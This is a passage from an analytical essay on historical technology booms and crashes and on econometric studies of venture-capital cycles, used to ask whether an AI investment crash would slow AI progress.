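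The US National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2020) counted $761 billion invested in American start-ups from 2010 to 2019, with more than $130 billion in both 2018 and 2019. These totals rule out a general collapse in funding, but they can't show how much of the investment was due to smartphones, because they include biotechnology and business software and don't separate out mobile apps.

Some observers feared a collapse. When US venture investment reached almost $59 billion in 2015, its highest since 2000, Fortune's *Decoding venture capital industry spin* (2016) questioned whether the industry was healthy and recalled the losses of the dot-com years. Annual investment later more than doubled.

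The main losers were older phone makers such as Nokia and BlackBerry, whose phone businesses shrank because the new platform succeeded. One likely reason there was no crash is that Apple and Google paid for the platform with profits from their other products. Another is that many app companies stayed private for years, so the public had few shares to bid up.

### Personal computers and the internet lasted despite one

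Venture investment in computer hardware grew more than eightfold between 1980 and 1983, when it made up 36% of the US total. IBM's entry into the personal computer market in 1981 had persuaded companies that the PC was a serious business machine, and many office workers wanted one to run spreadsheets.

The machines needed somewhere to store files, so makers of hard-disk drives became a favourite investment. The industry's sales rose from $27 million in 1978 to $1.3 billion in 1983, according to Gompers and Lerner (2003) in *Short-Term America Revisited?*. Investors expected far more. In mid-1983, twelve venture-backed drive makers had a combined stock market value of over $5 billion, according to the investor Seth Klarman, quoted in Novel Investor's *Speculative Market Myopia*. He counted 43 drive makers that received venture funding between 1977 and 1984. If each had planned to win a tenth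 of the market, together they would have been planning for more than four times the whole market. *Capital Market Myopia*, by Stevenson and Sahlman, uses this industry to show how investment decisions that each seem sensible can be disastrous together.

Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed drive maker lost 68% of its value. Many drive makers that were still private closed. Disk drives still kept improving. Bygrave, Lange and colleagues (2000), in *Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength*, found that only a handful of the start-ups survived, but these and IBM had come to dominate the world market.

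Investors pulled back from hardware makers but kept funding software for the PC. Venture investment in software grew from $18 million in 1980 to $356 million in 1983, and stayed at or above that level for the rest of the decade. In 1985, a founder had trouble raising money to build a new disk drive but much better prospects with a plan to write PC programs.

The internet boom started when the browser company Netscape listed its shares in August 1995. The stock market valued it at nearly $3 billion, though it had been only a business plan in early 1994, according to Financial History (2023). The number of US venture firms rose from 136 in 1994 to 632 in 2000. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, calculate that people with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000.

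At the peak, many customers paid less for goods than it cost to supply them. The chief executive of the online toy shop eToys said it was "losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand". In February 2000, thirteen months before it closed, eToys was worth $7.7 billion. That was 35% more than the Toys "R" Us chain, which took in as much in a day as eToys had in all of 1999.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index lost 77% between March 2000 and September 2002. New commitments to US venture funds fell from $105.8 billion in 2000 to $7.7 billion in 2002, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *New capital committed to U.S. venture capital funds* (2006). Some large funds were also giving back earlier commitments. After subtracting these, the National Venture Capital Association counted $1.9 billion for 2002. The median fund raised between 1998 and 2000 lost money for its investors.

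Even in 2003, near the bottom of the slump, venture firms invested more in internet companies than in any year before 1998. Amazon and eBay survived, and people kept moving their shopping and correspondence online.

The same records can be used to check Evans's statement that all investment "switches over" to a new platform. Between 1997 and 2000, the internet's share of US venture investment rose from 40% to 76%, but investment in everything else also grew, from $9.0 billion to $25.6 billion. Investment in biotechnology tripled, although its share of the total fell by more than half. In the three years after the peak, internet investment fell by 89% and biotechnology investment by 14%. The boom therefore seems to have attracted new money more than it diverted money from other fields. Gompers and Lerner thought that energy and advanced materials had nevertheless been underfunded, which could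 be true of particular technologies even though investment in the broad industrial and energy category grew.

Some of the new money funded near-identical companies, including nine online pet food suppliers. To see whether booms waste money more generally, Gompers and Lerner examined patents in twenty US manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992. In the 1% of cases with the most venture funding, each dollar had only about 15% less effect on patenting than usual. If the reduction were similar in larger booms, a several-fold rise in funding would still produce many more patents. However, the data end before the internet boom, when duplication may have been worse.

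Dot-com companies had huge stock market values but built little. Telecoms companies spent far more on construction, laying fibre-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko says traffic was only doubling each year, and that there was evidence of this at the time. Over three years, tenfold annual growth multiplies traffic by 1,000, while doubling multiplies it by 8. Several cable companies went bankrupt, and the survivors lost at least 90% of their peak value. The cable remained, and other companies later used it cheaply.

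### Clean energy and cryptocurrency

Rising oil prices and the prospect of climate laws set off the clean energy boom. Venture firms put more than $25 billion into clean energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it.

Clean-energy start-ups sold electricity and fuel, which customers choose mainly on price. A company with the first good spreadsheet could charge extra for something new, but a solar company had to compete with coal and gas almost at once. Cheap shale gas and cheap Chinese solar panels undercut many start-ups. The best-known failure was the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011 after borrowing about half a billion dollars under a US government guarantee.

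The price of solar panels fell by about 90% over the 2010s, as large manufacturers expanded and governments supported demand. A technology can therefore progress faster after venture investors leave, if someone else funds it. Solar panels already worked by then and mostly needed bigger factories. Start-ups with unproven designs had more trouble finding other backers.

Cryptocurrency had two booms. The Ethereum network, launched in 2015, made it easy to create and sell digital tokens, and start-ups raised billions of dollars this way in 2017 and 2018. Low interest rates helped set off the second boom. In both booms, many customers bought tokens mainly because they hoped to resell them at a higher price. Bitcoin fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to just over $3,000 a year later, and from about $69,000 in November 2021 to around $16,000 a year after that. The second crash also brought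 down lenders and exchanges, including FTX, whose customers lost access to billions of dollars.

Cryptocurrency development continued during the crash. In September 2022, Ethereum's developers changed how the network verifies transactions, which cut its electricity use by more than 99%. Bitcoin's price later passed its old peak. But few companies outside finance run their ordinary business on a blockchain, so cryptocurrency has lasted as a financial asset without becoming a general platform.

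### Expert systems, AI's own boom

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how the success of one such program, XCON, helped start a rush. The computer maker DEC used XCON, which began with 480 rules, to work out the parts each customer's order needed. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

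Governments added to the excitement. Japan had started a large project to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and the Stanford researcher Edward Feigenbaum warned that the US could lose the computer industry as it had lost television manufacturing. In 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA responded with its own programme, whose goals included self-driving military vehicles.

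*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985. That is more than a third of all US venture investment that year, so much of it probably came from large companies' budgets.

Some customers bought "shells", which were expert systems without any rules, and added their own. Others bought expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. According to *Symbolics Lisp Machines*, a recollection of Symbolics' early years, the company first aimed its machines at the MIT AI Lab and similar institutions. Much of the early demand for this hardware therefore came from people working on AI.

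Companies that bought software to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC employed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems. The programs were also unreliable outside the situations their rules covered. Senator adds that even a good diagnosis program saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. General-purpose workstations also overtook the Lisp machines and cost much less.

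None of the four best-known expert system companies still exists. DARPA's funding for expert systems rose from $3.6 million to $5.2 million between 1986 and 1988, then fell to $3 million, according to an anonymous online history, KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*. But the technology survived in other products. Oracle and other companies built rule-based processing into their database systems, and ideas that Lisp machines had brought to market, such as on-screen windows and automatic memory management, became normal on other computers.

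This is the clearest historical case of a reversal slowing AI research, at least in the US and Britain. Haigh describes a two-decade slump. But neural networks, the basis of today's AI, had little part in the boom. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, and researchers who believed in them kept working under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. When money leaves an approach that is close to its limits, progress slows less than the fall in spending suggests. The slump was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

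### Why some technologies have bubbles

Most histories of bubbles leave out the cases where no bubble formed. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying what champion racehorses eat without checking what the losing horses ate.

They therefore took their 58 technologies, which appeared between 1850 and 1970, from research on long waves in the economy. That research had identified them as economically important whether or not anyone speculated on them. For each one, they studied historical accounts and newspapers to learn how uncertain its business prospects were, what people said about it and who could invest. Where no record of share prices existed, they sometimes compiled one, as they did for the telephone by copying prices from old Boston newspapers. They then judged how extreme the price swings were, allowing for the fact that shares in new and uncertain businesses always move a lot.

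Besides uncertainty, a shared story and novice investors, Goldfarb and Kirsch found a fourth condition that makes a bubble more likely, which is the presence of "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the new technology. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, for example, 127 aviation-related companies listed their shares. They also note that insulin saved many children's lives but produced no speculation.

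Electric street lighting is close to a natural experiment, because the same technology arrived in two cities with different financial markets. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland in 1879, and wealthy local businessmen who knew him or his associates funded his company. They mostly kept their shares, which were hard to trade. In London, small investors could buy shares in Brush's British company and its offshoots and pay up to two weeks later. British electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, before their shares fell sharply.

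Deployment slowed after the London crash. Encouraged by the gas companies, Parliament passed a restrictive lighting law, and London went without electric light well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it. The gas companies would probably have fought electricity anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the crash. Still, the episode suggests that a crash can do damage through politics as well as through lack of money.

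Goldfarb and Kirsch then tested their conditions on 30 more recent technologies. According to their university's announcement, *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2019), the conditions helped separate speculation from reasonable risk-taking in every instance. In the book, they are more cautious, calling the conditions neither necessary nor sufficient and discussing technologies that should have produced a bubble but didn't.

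Part of their result follows from their definitions. They call any large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, but call it a bubble only if novice investors and a recognisable story were also present, so their bubbles will always involve novices and stories. A more informative test is whether the four conditions predict large price swings of any kind.

Journalists have since applied the framework to AI. A Wired article by Brian Merchant, quoted in the LessWrong post *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*, describes Goldfarb and Kirsch's scale from 0 to 8. Merchant gave AI the full 8, according to *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, a machine-written summary from AllMind AI. Such a score can help gauge the risk to shareholders but is very little help in predicting whether AI will last, because aircraft, transistors and broadcast radio all had bubbles, lasers and FM radio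 did not, and all five became major businesses.

### Signs that a technology will last

Share prices are a poor guide to which booms will last, and even to whether a crash is coming. US health-care shares more than doubled in the two years to April 1978, then gained over 65% a year on average for another three years.

Customers' behavior after the first purchase is a more useful guide to whether a technology will last than early sales. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems. Both started as bold ideas that might not work in practice, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both. Companies came to rely on the databases for everyday work, but most struggled to build the skills to use expert systems well. In 1985, the two might have looked equally promising from sales figures, but renewals and the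 number of specialists needed to keep each one running would have been more informative.

A second sign is whether anyone has measured the demand. The telecoms companies could have checked their belief in tenfold growth against actual traffic, as Odlyzko did. Measured use can still mislead if the seller subsidizes it. eToys' sales grew fast, but because it sold toys at a loss, those sales were weak evidence of how many people would pay the full price.

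Buyers' motives also matter. Someone who buys a spreadsheet because it saves an afternoon's work will keep using it if software shares fall, while a speculator who buys a token to resell has no reason to keep it once the price stops rising. Sales to other companies in the same boom are only slightly better evidence of lasting demand than sales to speculators, since those companies may lose their funding at the same time as the seller.

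None of these signs would have worked perfectly. Early solar panels depended on subsidies and would have failed a test of unsubsidised demand, yet solar power lasted. The signs are best at detecting weak demand at current prices, but they can miss a product that will sell easily once it costs a tenth as much.

### What a few cases can prove

Three of the six technologies in the table became general platforms: personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Even if the six were a random sample of all booms, the true share of booms that produce general platforms could plausibly be from about 12% to 88%. The sample is not random, because writers remember booms that ended in a famous success or crash and tend to forget modest ones that faded.

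The labels also depend on when the historian writes. Shares in Bell's telephone company rose from $145 in October 1881 to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884. This looked like a burst bubble, but the price later recovered to more than $200, and Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open what to call it. Clean energy looked like a failure in 2012 but much less so by 2020. Historians disagree on the number of AI slumps. Senator describes one that began in the mid-1970s, whereas Haigh says it never happened and that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s.

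We also can't rerun history without the boom. Internet use kept growing after 2000, but it might have grown faster if funding had stayed steady, or more slowly if nobody had overbuilt the networks. These cases show that a technology can keep advancing after a crash, but not how much the boom sped up progress or the crash slowed it.

### Fibre lasts longer than chips

Many people expect an AI crash to leave something useful behind, as the telecoms crash did when investors lost their money but the networks remained. In *Bubbles productive and unproductive*, DeLong (2025) expects AI's infrastructure and capabilities to persist even if many investors lose money. More generally, William Quinn and John Turner argue in *The Bubble Triangle* that a bubble can encourage people to start companies, leave behind technology that others build on, and fund projects that a more efficient market would not.

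An asset is useful after a crash only if it still works when demand returns and earns enough to cover its running costs. Odlyzko points out that Britain used nearly all the lines built in the railway mania of the 1840s, because fares covered the running costs even though they never repaid many of the investors. Fibre-optic cable doesn't last as long as a railway line, but much of the cost of installing it goes into digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades. An owner can replace the fibre inside them quite cheaply, or send more data through the old fibre by changing the equipment at each end.

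AI chips have much shorter lives than ducts. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School says in Transformer that companies may expect AI data centres to last only three to five years. If a crash left a duct with a 30-year life and a chip with a 5-year life idle for four years, the duct would have 87% of its life left and the chip only 20%.

A chip can also stop being worth running before it breaks. Suppose it costs $30,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to run, and earns $12,000 a year during the boom. If a crash cuts its earnings to $4,800 a year, the first owner can't recover the purchase price and may go bankrupt, but a buyer who gets the chip for $2,000 will keep it running. If newer chips then halve the price of computing, the old one will earn $2,400 a year, less than it costs to run, and its owner will switch it off.

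Greenstein also argues that AI data centres are hard to put to other uses, because their chips are inefficient at ordinary computing and companies often build them where land and power are cheap, far from most users. The distance matters less than it seems. A commenter on the article noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took around 500 milliseconds to begin an answer. Many of the chips that train models can also run them for customers, so a company that stopped training could still use or rent out much of its equipment.

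Perez makes a different objection. She calls railways and the internet infrastructure because they opened up new markets for many other businesses. AI data centres produce something to sell over an internet that already exists, so she compares them to very expensive steel plants.

How much the chips' short life matters depends on what causes the crash. The fibre lay idle because there was too little traffic to fill it. If AI share prices fell while customers still wanted more computing than was available, new owners would use the chips at once and little of their life would be wasted. If demand fell too, most of the chips would be obsolete before it recovered. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, but their next owner would have to fill them with new chips.

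In a crash, a company with enough cash could buy used chips very cheaply and speed up its research. It would have only a few years to use them, so the bargain is worth most to companies that already have experiments to run and customers to serve.

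## Statistical studies of venture funding cycles

A history of booms cannot show what would have happened without them. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing thousands of start-ups that raised money at different times or in different industries. Their studies test the first link of the claim, that a platform shift draws money, and part of the third, by examining whether extra money changes what companies invent.

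Funding and invention could rise together for two reasons. A promising technology may both attract investors and give engineers more to invent. Or investors may happen to have more money, which companies use to try things that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Extra money leads to more inventions only to the extent that the second explanation is true.

### Who responds to a hot market

Many people in the industry think venture investors simply overreact to rising share prices. To test this, Gompers, Kovner and colleagues reasoned in *Venture Capital Investment Cycles* (2005) that if booms are mostly mistakes, newcomers should rush in the most and experienced investors should hold back.

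They examined 42,559 American investments from 1975 to 1998, counting only the first time a venture firm invested in a given company. They measured how attractive an industry looked in two ways: by the number of its venture-backed companies that had recently gone public, and by the market value of its listed companies relative to the book value of their assets. On either measure, an industry in the top quarter received 22% more investments than one in the bottom quarter. The comparison controls for lasting differences between industries and for good and bad years that affected all of them.

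The most experienced venture firms increased their investments the most when many companies in an industry were going public. They made 9.2% more investments in the industry than when few were, while the least experienced firms made 1.2% fewer. The increase depended on experience in the same industry. Firms that had it invested 7.4% more in hot markets, when venture money is unusually plentiful, while firms with experience in other industries invested 2.0% less.

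Most of the extra money came from firms that already knew the industry, which fits poorly with the idea that investors abandon one field for another. But the researchers sorted companies into only nine broad industries, including "Internet and Computers". An investor who moved from PC software to websites would count as staying in the same industry, so the study could easily miss a platform shift within computing.

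Investments made in hot markets succeeded slightly less often than others, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Experienced firms' results worsened less than those of inexperienced firms.

The weak point of the study by Gompers and colleagues is its definition of success. They counted any company that listed, registered to list, merged or was acquired, which covered about 54% of investments. A company that returned a hundred times its investors' money counts the same as one that barely repaid them. They found prices for only 1,263 of the 3,650 mergers and acquisitions. The data also stop before the largest boom, in 1999 and 2000.

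Experienced investors might be good at timing the stock market but no better than others at judging technology. Janeway and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Josh Lerner that experienced venture firms were especially good at taking companies public at market peaks. An investor who expects to sell before prices fall has reason to buy more in a hot market. The study is therefore good evidence that money follows stock market signals, but weaker evidence that those signals identify the best ideas.

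### How much of the money goes into higher prices

When more money flows into venture funds, they can back more companies or pay more for the same ones. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *Money chasing deals*, measured the effect on prices using data on more than 4,000 ventures from 1987 to 1995. According to Janeway and colleagues, Gompers and Lerner found that doubling the money committed to venture funds raised start-up valuations by 7% to 20%.

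Suppose, for example, that venture funds have $100 million and buy a quarter of each of 20 start-ups, at $5 million per stake. Their money then doubles to $200 million and valuations rise by 20%, the top of the range. A stake now costs $6 million, so the funds can buy 33. Of the extra $100 million, $20 million goes into higher prices for the original 20 stakes and about $80 million goes to 13 more start-ups. The original start-ups usually receive the $20 million as cash, because venture funds usually buy new shares from the company.

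Gompers and Lerner found no relation between changes in valuations and whether the start-ups eventually succeeded. They also found that valuations rose most in the states with the most venture activity. They concluded that investors were competing for a limited number of attractive deals.

The 7% to 20% estimate is an average over many industries, most of which had room for new companies. The effect on prices could be much larger in an industry where only a few firms can use the money.

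### What an instrument is

Valuations might have risen because start-ups had become more promising, which would also have attracted money. To rule this out, economists look for an instrument, which is something that changes how much money start-ups can get but has no other connection with how they turn out. If start-ups' results change with the instrument, the money is the likely reason.

Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner used the 1979 change to US pension rules to estimate the effect of venture capital on patents, because regulators didn't make the change in response to better ideas at start-ups. Gompers and Lerner report that a dollar of venture capital produced three to four times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital was less than 3% as large as corporate research spending, but it may have accounted for about 10% of industrial inventions.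 The estimate depends heavily on one rule change, and patents are a rough measure of invention.

In their study of valuations, Gompers and Lerner used data on how much money buyout funds raised. These funds buy established companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into "private equity" as a whole, which includes both buyout and venture funds. When they increase that total, venture funds receive more money even if nothing has changed for start-ups.

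### Riskier start-ups in hot markets

In a 2013 study, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used almost the same instrument to test whether plentiful money changes the kind of start-up investors back. They followed 12,285 American start-ups from their first early-stage round, raised between 1985 and 2004, to the end of 2010. They called a quarter active if more start-ups than usual for that period raised a first round.

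| | First round in an active quarter | First round in a quieter quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| **Start-ups that listed** | | |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Average money raised before listing | $51 million | $32 million |
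| Patents from the three years after the first round | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent within three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

More failures together with larger successes suggest that investors chose riskier companies in hot markets, not simply worse ones.

The averages in the table exaggerate the difference in value, because a company that listed in 1999 got a high price whatever its quality. The researchers therefore compared companies that listed in the same year, allowing for their industry, age, revenue and the money they had raised. They then compared a quarter busier than 75% of all quarters with one busier than only 25%. A start-up from the busier quarter had a 35% chance of failing, compared with 20% for one from the quieter quarter, and was worth $54 million more if it listed.

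Start-ups funded in hot markets were worth about 17% more than average when they listed, which isn't enough to make up for having fewer listings. Every 100 of these start-ups produced 10 listings, worth as much as 11.7 average ones, while the quieter quarters produced 13 listings per 100. This rough calculation leaves out companies acquired by larger firms. It suggests that hot markets widened the range of outcomes without clearly raising the total value.

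The money may have caused the change, or a risky new technology, such as the internet, may have appeared and attracted investors. To separate these explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier, since venture funds take one to three years to invest their money.

Their estimates imply that when buyout funds had raised twice as much, venture firms backed about 39% more new start-ups, and each start-up was about 5 percentage points more likely to fail. Two such doublings in buyout fundraising almost double the number of start-ups (1.39 × 1.39 = 1.93), so doubling the number of start-ups through extra money raises the failure rate by about 10 points. The simple comparison, without the instrument, gives almost the same figure. The effect remained when the researchers looked only at changes in funding that came from pension funds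 and endowments, which suggests that new technology does not explain the whole pattern.

With the instrument, doubling the number of start-ups also raised the value of those that went public by about 38%, although the margin of error is wide. These companies had about 17% more patents, and each patent received about 13% more citations.

A rush of new investors could explain some of this, so the researchers compared each venture firm's investments in hot markets with its own investments in quieter ones, and the pattern remained. Venture firms backed younger start-ups when money was plentiful and shared each deal with fewer other investors. Start-ups failed more often in hot markets regardless of who backed them, but the larger successes went mainly to experienced firms, those with at least five investments in the previous two years. For less experienced firms, the increase in value was too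 small to distinguish from zero.

These findings can be consistent with the earlier evidence that a dollar of venture capital had about 15% less effect on patenting in the very hottest markets, because the earlier study measured patents per dollar and this one measured patents per successful company. In the table, start-ups from active quarters had 20% more patents but raised about 60% more money before listing. A boom can make the best companies more inventive and still produce fewer inventions per dollar.

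The evidence on invention has a large gap because Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf matched patents only to companies that went public, about a tenth of the sample. They could not tell whether the start-ups that failed had been working on new ideas or copying other people's.

The internet boom also strongly influences the results. Without the start-ups that first raised money from 1998 to 2000, the effect on failure falls by more than half, though the effect on value hardly changes. The study covers 80 quarters, but they contain only a few complete booms and busts.

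The instrument could also be flawed. Low interest rates, for example, might encourage pension funds to put more into buyouts and also make investors more willing to gamble on start-ups two years later. It is somewhat reassuring that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found a similar pattern in a 2011 draft, which used a different database of 14,667 start-ups and a different instrument, the number of venture-backed companies that had listed 9 to 12 quarters earlier.

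### Small bets after cloud computing

Venture funding can also shift because start-ups become cheaper to test. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studies this using the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud service, which let internet start-ups rent servers as they needed them.

The researchers compared start-ups before and after 2006 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. This helps separate the effect of cheap servers from the many other changes in those years. They sorted industries by how often company descriptions contained words such as "online" and "hosting". Eight industries, including software and retail, stood to gain from cheap servers. The others, such as drugs, semiconductors and energy, had little use for them.

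In the industries that gained from the cloud, the number of start-ups raising a first round rose from about 375 a year before the launch to more than 700 a year afterwards. In the other industries, it rose from about 350 to 450, or roughly 30%. At that rate, the first group would have reached about 480 a year. The remaining 220 or so are the estimated effect of the cloud.

The method assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the event. Nobody can prove this, but the researchers found no sign that the groups were already diverging before 2006. The results also hardly changed when they left out smartphone app companies or the crisis year of 2009. Investors might have moved money from drug or energy companies to websites, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The researchers checked which kinds of venture fund were raising money and found no evidence of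 such a shift.

First rounds in the industries that benefited from the cloud became 15% to 27% smaller than they would otherwise have been. By three years after the first round, however, surviving companies had raised as much as those in other industries. The cloud had mainly let them delay large expenses until they knew more.

Investors used the savings to back more start-ups, an approach often called "spray and pray". The typical fund made about three more first investments every four years in the industries that benefited. Investors were 14% to 21% less likely to take a seat on a start-up's board and more likely to stop funding it after one round. They also backed younger founders with less experience of starting companies.

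Ewens and colleagues again had to distinguish long shots from poor companies. Suppose a start-up will be worth $30 million if it passes its first test. If it has a one-in-five chance of passing, it is worth $6 million beforehand, and passing multiplies its value by five. If it has a one-in-ten chance, it is worth $3 million, and passing multiplies its value by ten. Larger jumps in value are therefore a sign of long shots. The researchers found that the start-ups failed more often after 2006, but that those reaching a second round had risen 15% to 20% more in value than comparable start-ups elsewhere. Successful ones also sold or went public at higher values relative to the money they had raised.

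Ewens and colleagues argue that this change has made it harder to fund complex technologies, such as cancer treatments and renewable energy, whose first experiments are expensive and reveal little. The figures support only a relative decline. The share of first rounds going to industries that did not gain from the cloud fell from about 48% to 39%, but the number of start-ups in those industries grew. The study measures investments, so the effect on invention is an inference. It still gives reason for caution about using the number of new start-ups to measure technical progress.

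### Venture-backed invention in downturns

If hot markets encourage riskier ideas, cold ones should discourage them. *Financial Distancing* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) compared venture-backed companies' patents from recessions with those from other periods between 1976 and 2017. Other inventors cited the recession patents less often. These patents were also less original, which usually means they drew on a narrower range of earlier work, and less general, meaning that later patents in fewer fields built on them.

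The researchers also found that early-stage venture activity in the United States fell by 38% in the first two months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while late-stage activity changed little. Travel restrictions probably explain some of the decline, since investors like to meet founders before investing. The decline was brief, and venture investment reached a record in 2021.

Invention usually declines in recessions, so venture-backed companies need to be compared with other companies. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, found that venture-backed companies produced better patents than the rest of the economy, but that their inventions rose and fell more with the business cycle. A further revision, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traced much of this greater sensitivity to places where venture firms cluster. In downturns, investors there were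 more likely to give early-stage money to less inventive companies that were closer to making a profit.

The theory of financing risk predicts this, but a recession affects more than the supply of money. Customers cut their budgets, and founders may put off an ambitious idea until sales recover. Comparing venture-backed companies with others removes only some of these effects, because a recession may hurt start-ups with novel products more than established firms.

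A study by Richard Townsend gets closer to separating the effect of the supply of funding from that of the quality of the companies. Janeway and colleagues report that after the dot-com crash, venture firms with more money in information technology were more likely to stop funding companies in other fields, such as biotechnology. The firms' losses on internet companies had not made the biotechnology companies worse businesses. A fall in AI shares could harm unrelated start-ups in the same way, and an AI company could lose funding because of its investors' losses in other fields.

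### From small start-ups to AI laboratories

The start-ups in these studies raised far less than today's AI laboratories. The average first round in the 2013 study was $5.5 million. The AI laboratory Recursive had raised $650 million by mid-2026, about 120 times as much. At an average of $5.5 million, the study's 12,285 start-ups raised about $68 billion in first rounds over twenty years, before adjusting for inflation. A single $20 billion round for an AI laboratory is about 30% of that total.

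The results probably apply best to companies that build products on rented AI models, since these companies can also test their products cheaply. We could therefore expect many small bets, a high failure rate and a few very large successes. This pattern would mainly affect the deployment of AI.

Frontier laboratories look more like the drug and energy companies because their tests are expensive. They have one advantage over drug companies, which is that they can learn something about a large training run from smaller ones. But they can't learn everything about a large model this way, and even small runs need scarce chips.

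The 2013 study also measures a hot market by the number of start-ups that raise a first round, whatever the amount. Funding for AI laboratories can grow enormously while that number stays flat or falls. Janeway and colleagues describe evidence from Shai Bernstein and co-authors that the rise of very large late-stage rounds since 2014 coincided with fewer early-stage start-ups, especially in industries that received the most late-stage money. A boom of this kind might not encourage the variety of experiments that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found.

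A few investors also have much more influence than the averages suggest. The 50 largest fund-raisers took in more than half of all venture capital raised from 2014 to 2018, according to Janeway and colleagues. Lerner and Nanda, in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, list this concentration among their main concerns about venture capital. The fate of five laboratories can depend on the decisions of a few people, whereas the failure rate across thousands of start-ups is fairly predictable.

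Much of the laboratories' money comes from large technology companies, which don't follow a pension fund's target for private equity. The instrument is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if Microsoft or Nvidia changed its plans. The effect on prices could also be larger than 7% to 20%, because the supply of frontier laboratories can't grow quickly. A new one needs experienced researchers and enough chips, whereas a new website company can start within months of getting money.

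Patents are a poor measure of progress at these laboratories too, because a laboratory can keep a training method secret or publish it without patenting it. Even a complete count of inventions would not show how much sooner they arrived.

The finding about downturns may be easier to apply. A laboratory that needs outside money would have good reason to favour products that bring in revenue soon over research that might take years. If laboratories did so, a loss of funding would slow frontier development more than deployment, at least at those without a rich corporate owner.

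## Employment records: whether skilled workers follow the money

Most start-ups spend much of their money on salaries, so if venture funding speeds up a technology, it should do so partly by moving engineers and scientists into it. This is the second link in the claim, that money draws people. Researchers can test this link with employment records, which track workers from job to job, including for years after a boom has ended.

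The effect of new funding on research labour depends on where the hired workers come from. Suppose ten laboratories employ 100 researchers each, and one of them raises a large sum and hires 50 more. If it hires physicists and new graduates, the field grows to 1,050 researchers. If it hires from the other nine, the field still has 1,000, and the money has mostly raised their pay. Only new people clearly add to research labour, which is an input in models of AI progress, alongside compute. A researcher who changes employer may still get more done if the new laboratory has more chips.

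### Start-up jobs in hot markets

The most detailed test is Bai's *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (2025). She matched a database of venture deals to online professional profiles, which gave her about 39,000 US start-ups and more than 700,000 graduates who started jobs at them between 2003 and 2018. About 42% of the jobs were technical and 48% were in business or management. She sorted the start-ups into local markets, each covering one industry in one metropolitan area, such as energy in Austin.

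To separate the effect of money from that of better business prospects, Bai built an instrument from how much each venture firm invested elsewhere. Venture firms tend to keep investing in markets they know. If a firm with a large share of one local market starts to invest more in the rest of the country, the local market will probably get more money too, whatever its own prospects.

Bai gives the example of SoftBank, which closed a $93 billion fund in 2017. The number of its US investments grew by 74% between 2016 and 2018, compared with 15% for New Enterprise Associates, another large investor. Funding was therefore likely to rise more in markets that had relied more on SoftBank in 2013. Bai also allowed for nationwide changes in each industry and for changes in each state, and she got similar results when she divided the economy into 41 industries instead of seven.

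Doubling the venture money in a local market raised employment at its start-ups by 39%, hires by 31% and departures by 44%. (The coefficients in the study's table imply slightly smaller increases of 36% for employment and 29% for hires.) The 95% range for employment is wide, from about 13% to 62%. More money does draw people to start-ups, but employment grows by a smaller percentage than funding. Some of the remaining money probably goes into higher pay, equipment and cash reserves.

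Much of the extra hiring also replaced people who had left. In the average local market, start-ups hired 27 people a year and lost 14. A 31% rise in hires therefore adds about 8 people, while a 44% rise in departures removes about 6, offsetting roughly three quarters of the extra hires.

Some of the people who left did not move to another venture-backed company. On average, 62% of workers were still at a venture-backed company two years after joining one, counting companies such as Google and Meta that once had venture backing. The figure was 3.4 percentage points lower for those who joined when local funding had doubled. The higher failure rate of start-ups funded in hot markets, which Bai also found, probably explains many of the departures. Successful company sales and stock market listings don't explain them, because the result hardly changed when Bai left out jobs that began in the three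 years before such an event.

She then followed the workers' careers, measuring a job's seniority by the years people typically take to reach that title in that industry and size of company. Technical workers who joined after local funding had doubled made 15% less progress than average over the next five years, a setback of about nine months. Workers in business and management had no clear setback.

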